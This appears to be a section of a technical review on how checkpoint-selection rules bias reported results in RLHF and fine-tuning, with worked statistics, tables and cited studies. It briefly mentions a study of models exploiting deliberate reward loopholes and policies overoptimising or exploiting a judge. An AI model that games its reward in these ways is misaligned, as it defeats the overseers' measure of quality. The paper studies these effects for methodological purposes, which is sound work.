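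RLOO also beat DPO, so PPO's lead over DPO does not imply that PPO is better than RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO with four responses beat DPO by 11.3, 4.7 and 2.2 points. The two comparisons used different models, data and tests, so we can't compare PPO with RLOO by subtracting one lead from the other. In both, the better method trained on fresh responses from the current policy.

PPO's clipping and value network add very little when the reward model scores only complete responses and the trainer takes a few gradient steps per batch, as in these experiments. Clipping helps more when the trainer takes many steps on each batch, which can be attractive when generating responses is slow. A value network helps more when rewards arrive partway through a response, because its estimates can then show which part went well. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that they did not test leave-one-out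 baselines with such intermediate rewards.

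## How does the choice of checkpoint change the reported result?

A training run saves many checkpoints, but a results table usually shows one figure per method, so that figure depends on the rule used to select the checkpoint. Some rules add a point or two to a win rate by luck alone. Others favour models that have trained too long, or rank an unstable method above a steady one.

### The rules in use

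The simplest rule is to fix the length of the run in advance and test the last checkpoint. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) followed this rule for their baseline, a model that writes code to redraw an image, which they trained with GRPO for 125 iterations. The reward measured whether the code ran and how closely the drawing matched the image, so no learned reward model was involved. Fixing the run length requires no extra data and leaves researchers nothing to choose after they see the scores, but the result still depends on the length they pick.

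Ahmadian and colleagues reported each method's win rate at the checkpoint with the highest test reward, and they measured both win rate and reward on the same 1,000 test prompts. In the table caption, they called the figures "final win-rates" and gave the selection rule in the next sentence, so a reader who misses that sentence could take them for results from the end of training.

Wang and colleagues chose Nemotron's checkpoint by its score on MT-Bench, one of the three benchmarks they reported. They did not use the other two, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2, to choose it, but all three use the same judge. If a checkpoint scored well on MT-Bench because the judge favored its style, that style would also raise its scores on the other two, and adding more prompts would not correct for this.

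Other researchers choose the checkpoint using separate data. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to understand implied meanings, such as "This town is a chimney" for a dirty town. They saved a checkpoint at every step and scored each one on up to 600 newly generated questions, after removing any that also appeared in the training data. They chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, or the later one if there was a tie, and reported results on four benchmarks that shared no questions with this set.

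Tian and colleagues followed the same principle for their own method. They collected 1,095 images from 2026 or later, used 150 to choose a checkpoint, and kept the other 945 for testing. On those 945, the chosen model's code ran successfully 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the baseline after 100 further iterations of ordinary training. With only 150 images, a success rate near 92% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so they could easily have missed the best checkpoint. That would lower performance somewhat, but it would not bias the result on the 945 test images.

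Choosing a checkpoint on separate data helps avoid picking one that scored well by luck, but it doesn't protect against a flawed reward. Park and colleagues chose checkpoints using the same judge that supplied the training reward, which was an untrained copy of the model. The judge agreed with people on 80% of the 100 examples checked. If training had taught the model to exploit the judge's errors, this selection rule would have favoured the checkpoint that exploited them most.

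A fifth rule, called UGCS, uses only the training logs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, rank checkpoints by the model's rewards on its hardest recent training questions.

Researchers can also report the whole training curve instead of choosing one checkpoint. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, trained models on rewards with deliberate loopholes and measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned exploiting them. They started with the earliest checkpoint that had a recorded reward, then repeatedly took the next one whose reward was at least 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also included the checkpoint with the highest reward and the final model. Three runs in one setting gave 21 checkpoints, and three in another gave 35.

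Spacing checkpoints by reward gives more detail where the reward changes quickly. But this version adds checkpoints only as the reward reaches new highs, so only the final model would show a late fall in reward. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so 21 checkpoints from three runs are much weaker evidence than 21 separate runs.

### How much too good does the best checkpoint look?

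Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints that are all equally good, with a true win rate of 70%. If a judge tests each one on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1000}$, or 1.45 points. The checkpoint with the highest measured win rate ranks first only by chance, and its measured rate overstates its true rate by about 2.2 points on average.

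For $K$ equally good checkpoints whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected excess is

$$\sigma\,m_K,\qquad m_K=K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. Any of the $K$ errors can be the largest, which gives the factor $K$. The other $K-1$ must then all be smaller, which has probability $\Phi(z)^{K-1}$. For ten checkpoints $m_K$ is 1.54, and $1.54\times1.45=2.2$.

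| Checkpoints compared | Expected excess in the best win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points |

The excess grows slowly with $K$, but $K$ counts every candidate the researchers chose from. Ten checkpoints from each of five runs with different settings give $K = 50$.

If two methods have the same number of candidates and similar noise, selection inflates both figures by about the same amount, so the gap between them is roughly right. If one method has 10 candidates and the other has 50, the second method's figure is inflated by an extra point. In the Nemotron experiments, the search over settings was much larger for PPO than for REINFORCE. If Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose between settings, PPO had more chances of a lucky score, so selection would have narrowed REINFORCE's lead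 on that benchmark.

Reporting the highest-scoring checkpoint inflates the result most when all the checkpoints are equally good. If one checkpoint is truly 5 points ahead of the rest, it will nearly always score highest despite noise, so its score is inflated very little and selection finds a better model.

### Shared test prompts reduce the excess

Researchers normally test all the checkpoints on the same prompts, which makes the problem smaller. If the test set happens to contain many easy prompts, all ten win rates rise together, and this doesn't affect which one is highest. The excess comes only from luck that is specific to one checkpoint. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the excess becomes

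$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K.$$

A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves it, from 2.2 points to 1.1.

Researchers can estimate this from the judge's verdicts. Suppose two checkpoints have the same true win rate, and the verdicts on them differ for a share $d$ of the $n$ prompts. The difference between their measured win rates then has variance $d/n$. It also equals $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the excess is

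$$m_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

Two unrelated models that each win on 70% of prompts would get different verdicts on 42% of them, which gives the original excess of 2.2 points. If the verdicts differ on 20% of prompts, the excess is 1.5 points, and at 10% it is 1.1. Checkpoints a few dozen steps apart often write similar responses, so the lower values are probably more realistic. Luck the checkpoints share still makes the reported win rate uncertain, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

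Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the excess directly in 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. For each run, they split the test questions in half at random 200 times. Each time, they chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves.

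The selected checkpoint beat the last one by an average of 1.33 points on the half of the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Almost all of the apparent gain was luck, even though every checkpoint was tested on the same questions. Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same questions would have overstated the improvement by more than a point.

### Choosing by reward and reporting the win rate

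Ahmadian and colleagues chose the checkpoint by average reward but reported its win rate, so only part of this luck carries over to the reported result. Let $q$ be the correlation between the checkpoint-specific errors in average reward and those in win rate. The expected excess in the reported win rate is then $q$ times what it would be if they had chosen the checkpoint by win rate. If that excess would have been 1.5 points and $q$ is 0.3, the expected excess is about half a point.

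The errors in reward and win rate are correlated because both are measured on the same prompts. A checkpoint that happens to answer these prompts unusually well gets a higher reward and a higher win rate. But if a quirk of the reward model raised its reward, its win rate does not benefit unless GPT-4 has the same quirk. Measuring the win rate on a second set of 1,000 prompts would remove the remaining excess in the win rate.

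Chance probably had little influence on which checkpoint was selected in those experiments. For Llama trained with RLOO on assistant dialogues, the scores of individual responses had a variance of 3.1, so an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.056. If the reward rises by a few tenths of a point between checkpoints, the rise is several times the standard error, and the selection mainly reflects the trend in reward.

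### A rising reward favours late checkpoints

If the proxy reward rises throughout the run, choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward means choosing the last one, so the result still depends on when the researchers ended the run. That checkpoint may also be overoptimised, because the gold reward may have peaked much earlier.

The rule can also change which method looks better. Suppose two methods follow the same curve of gold reward against distance from the starting policy, but the first moves along it twice as fast. The proxy reward rises throughout both runs, so the rule selects the last checkpoint of each.

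| Run length | Faster method | Slower method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| 200 steps | 1.10 | 1.79 |

The table shows gold reward on the invented curve from the discussion of when to stop. The faster method scores higher if training stops at step 100, and the slower one scores higher if it stops at step 200. Both can reach 1.79, so the reversal comes entirely from the stopping point. Researchers who chose checkpoints with an independent judge would have found the peak in both cases, provided the runs were long enough to reach it.

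The highest-reward rule does protect against a collapse in the proxy reward itself, because it picks a checkpoint from before the collapse. PPO's very low win rate with Llama was measured at its highest-reward checkpoint, so a late crash in reward did not cause it.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward model score suits DPO less well because DPO does not optimize that score. Its highest-scoring checkpoint may not be the one that people or GPT-4 would prefer. If Ahmadian and colleagues had chosen every checkpoint by win rate on separate prompts, DPO might have done somewhat better against the other methods.

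### The best point can hide an unstable run

Reporting each method's best checkpoint can reverse a ranking even without sampling error. For example, the true win rates of two invented methods might change as follows.

| Step | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 61% |
| 200 | 63% | 70% |
| 300 | 66% | 55% |
| 400 | 68% | 72% |
| 500 | 69% | 60% |
| 600 | 69% | 57% |

Method B scores higher when each method is judged by its best checkpoint (72% against 69%), but Method A scores higher at the last checkpoint (69% against 57%) and on average over the last three (68.7% against 63.0%). A table with only the best checkpoints would show B as a 3-point improvement and omit its 15-point drop over the next 200 steps.

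Which figure matters depends on how a developer would use the method. A developer who tests every 100 steps on a good set of separate prompts can keep B's checkpoint from step 400 and get a better model than A offers, but one who saves a checkpoint only every 300 steps gets 55% or 57% from B. B might also peak at another step or a lower level with a different seed, so the step number from a published run is of little use. Almost any checkpoint from the second half of A's run is fine.

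Sampling error makes the problem worse. An unstable method's checkpoints vary more in performance, and both this variation and sampling error raise its highest measured score.

Researchers who use a checkpoint rule must also choose which run to report. Park and colleagues applied their rule to several runs of their method with a 14-billion-weight model. In their main table, the model scores 86.5% on a test of implied answers. They also report the average over three runs, which is lower at 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

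Researchers training agents to play video games argued over checkpoint choice in the 2010s. Papers on Atari games often reported an agent's best score from tests at intervals during training, and some averaged only the best few runs. Critics objected that this rewarded unstable methods and lucky seeds. In 2018 Machado and colleagues recommended reporting average scores at fixed points in training, over several runs.

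The main defence of reporting the best score was that a saved agent does not get worse, so anyone who wants one strong player can keep the best. This is reasonable for games, where the score is the actual goal and a simulator can easily replay the chosen agent hundreds of times. With RLHF, the score that can be computed automatically is only a proxy for the goal and human judgements are expensive, so it is much harder to know that the chosen checkpoint is the best.

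### Does choosing a checkpoint beat keeping the last one?

The best recent evidence comes from two studies, neither of which used a learned reward model. Chang and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, and Nguyen and colleagues studied GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

Chang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint using separate validation questions. The first takes the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The second takes the checkpoint that most often gives the run's most common answer to each question, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The third takes the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers. The table shows each method's gain in test accuracy over the last checkpoint, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

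| Selection rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement between checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Neither of the first two rules clearly beat the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues describe these gains as unresolved and warn that an interval containing zero does not prove the rules are equal. The intervals are narrow, though, so an average gain of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely. The effect also varied between settings. In mathematics, choosing by validation accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 combinations of model, data and training method, and hurt in 10.

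Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss gave worse results than using the last checkpoint. The two other selection rules beat validation loss by 0.7 to 1.1 points, but these margins overstate the improvement over the last checkpoint. Comparing a new selection rule only with validation loss can mislead in the same way.

Selecting checkpoints by accuracy worked slightly better with more validation data. Going from 32 questions to about 310 improved the result by 0.32 points in mathematics, and going from 32 to 1,024 improved it by 0.87 points on common-sense questions. Even with the larger sets, the selected checkpoint was not clearly better than the last one. A run's best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points, but apparently few checkpoints were much better than the last one.

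Nguyen and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with UGCS. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights on three sets of mathematics problems, using three random seeds for each combination. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints. To score a checkpoint, UGCS takes the training questions from the preceding 100 steps and ranks them by the model's uncertainty, which is the average negative log-probability per token of its answers. It then averages the rewards for the most uncertain few percent. The idea is that success on hard questions is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones. The training logs already contain all of these numbers, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

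UGCS was reported to be best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons. The table averages the reported accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training set.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 37.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 20.4% |
| Highest training reward | 38.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| Highest validation reward | 38.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 19.8% |
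| UGCS | 39.1% | 6.7% | 10.5% | 23.1% |

UGCS beat the last checkpoint by 1.2 points on average, but nearly all of this gain came from MATH-500 and AMC 2023. The gains on the other two benchmarks were 0.0 and 0.4 points. The MATH-500 result is weak evidence because Nguyen and colleagues also used that benchmark to decide what percentage of questions to keep, separately for each model and training set. The AMC 2023 result is weak evidence because the benchmark has so few problems. The paper lists 50, but the reported scores fit 40, in which case one problem is worth 2.5 points in a single run.

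The error bars on AMC 2023 are also wide. The 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model, trained on one of the three problem sets, scored 50.8% with UGCS (standard deviation 1.2 points over three seeds), 47.5% at the last checkpoint (4.3 points) and 52.5% at the checkpoint chosen by validation reward (13.9 points). The largest gain in the study was 9.2 points, for the same model with another training set. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives an interval of about ±10 points around that gain. The scores come from the same three runs, so a paired comparison might be more precise.

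UGCS also relies on few questions. Each step used 8 questions, so a window of 100 steps has 800. For the smallest model, Nguyen and colleagues kept the hardest 3%, or 24 questions. If the average rewards on hard questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the checkpoint's score has a standard error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each window contains different questions, so this error does not cancel between checkpoints as it would with a shared test set.

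They found that windows of only 10 steps worked about as well. Three percent of 80 questions is two or three, which seems too few to identify the best of ten checkpoints. A simpler explanation is that the checkpoints were close in quality and most choices among them would have given similar results.

In this study, choosing the checkpoint by validation reward, the standard approach in machine learning, did slightly worse than using the last checkpoint, by 0.2 points on average. The last checkpoint was a strong default both here and in the study of supervised fine-tuning.

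Reporting the last checkpoint is probably a weaker default when training uses a learned reward model. Supervised fine-tuning imitates known answers, and a program that checks mathematics is hard to exploit, so there is little reason to expect training with either to make the model steadily worse late in a run. A policy trained against a reward model can be far past its peak by the last step, and an independent judge might score an earlier checkpoint many points higher. The gain from checkpoint selection in RLHF has not been tested as carefully, with one set of prompts for choosing the checkpoint and another for reporting the result.

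### What a paper should disclose

Readers can correct for a selection rule, at least roughly, if they know what it was. A paper should give them the following:

- **The rule and when the researchers fixed it.** A rule written down before the results came in leaves less room for luck than one chosen afterwards. Every method in a comparison should follow the same rule.
- **The number of candidates.** This means the length of each run, the spacing of the checkpoints, and the number of runs and settings tried for each method. Without these, nobody can estimate the excess in the best score.
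- **The data and score used for choosing.** The paper should state whether the same prompts, the same judge or the training reward model also produced the reported results. If they did, the result needs a second test on new prompts.
- **The last checkpoint's result beside the chosen one.** Chang and colleagues recommend reporting this gain separately from any gain over another selection rule. A large gap tells readers that the method needs careful stopping.
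- **The whole curve.** Proxy reward, an independent judge's score and KL divergence over the course of training show whether the chosen checkpoint sits on a plateau or a spike, and whether the proxy was still rising when quality fell.
- **Every seed.** The researchers should apply the rule to each run separately and report the average and spread, because the best checkpoint of the best run combines two kinds of luck.

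Most of this requires no extra training, although testing more checkpoints takes additional judge calls. A statement as short as this invented example can be adequate: "We ran each method with three seeds for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. In each run we chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate on 300 validation prompts, and we report its win rate on 1,000 other prompts. The chosen checkpoints averaged 70.4% and the last ones 66.1%."
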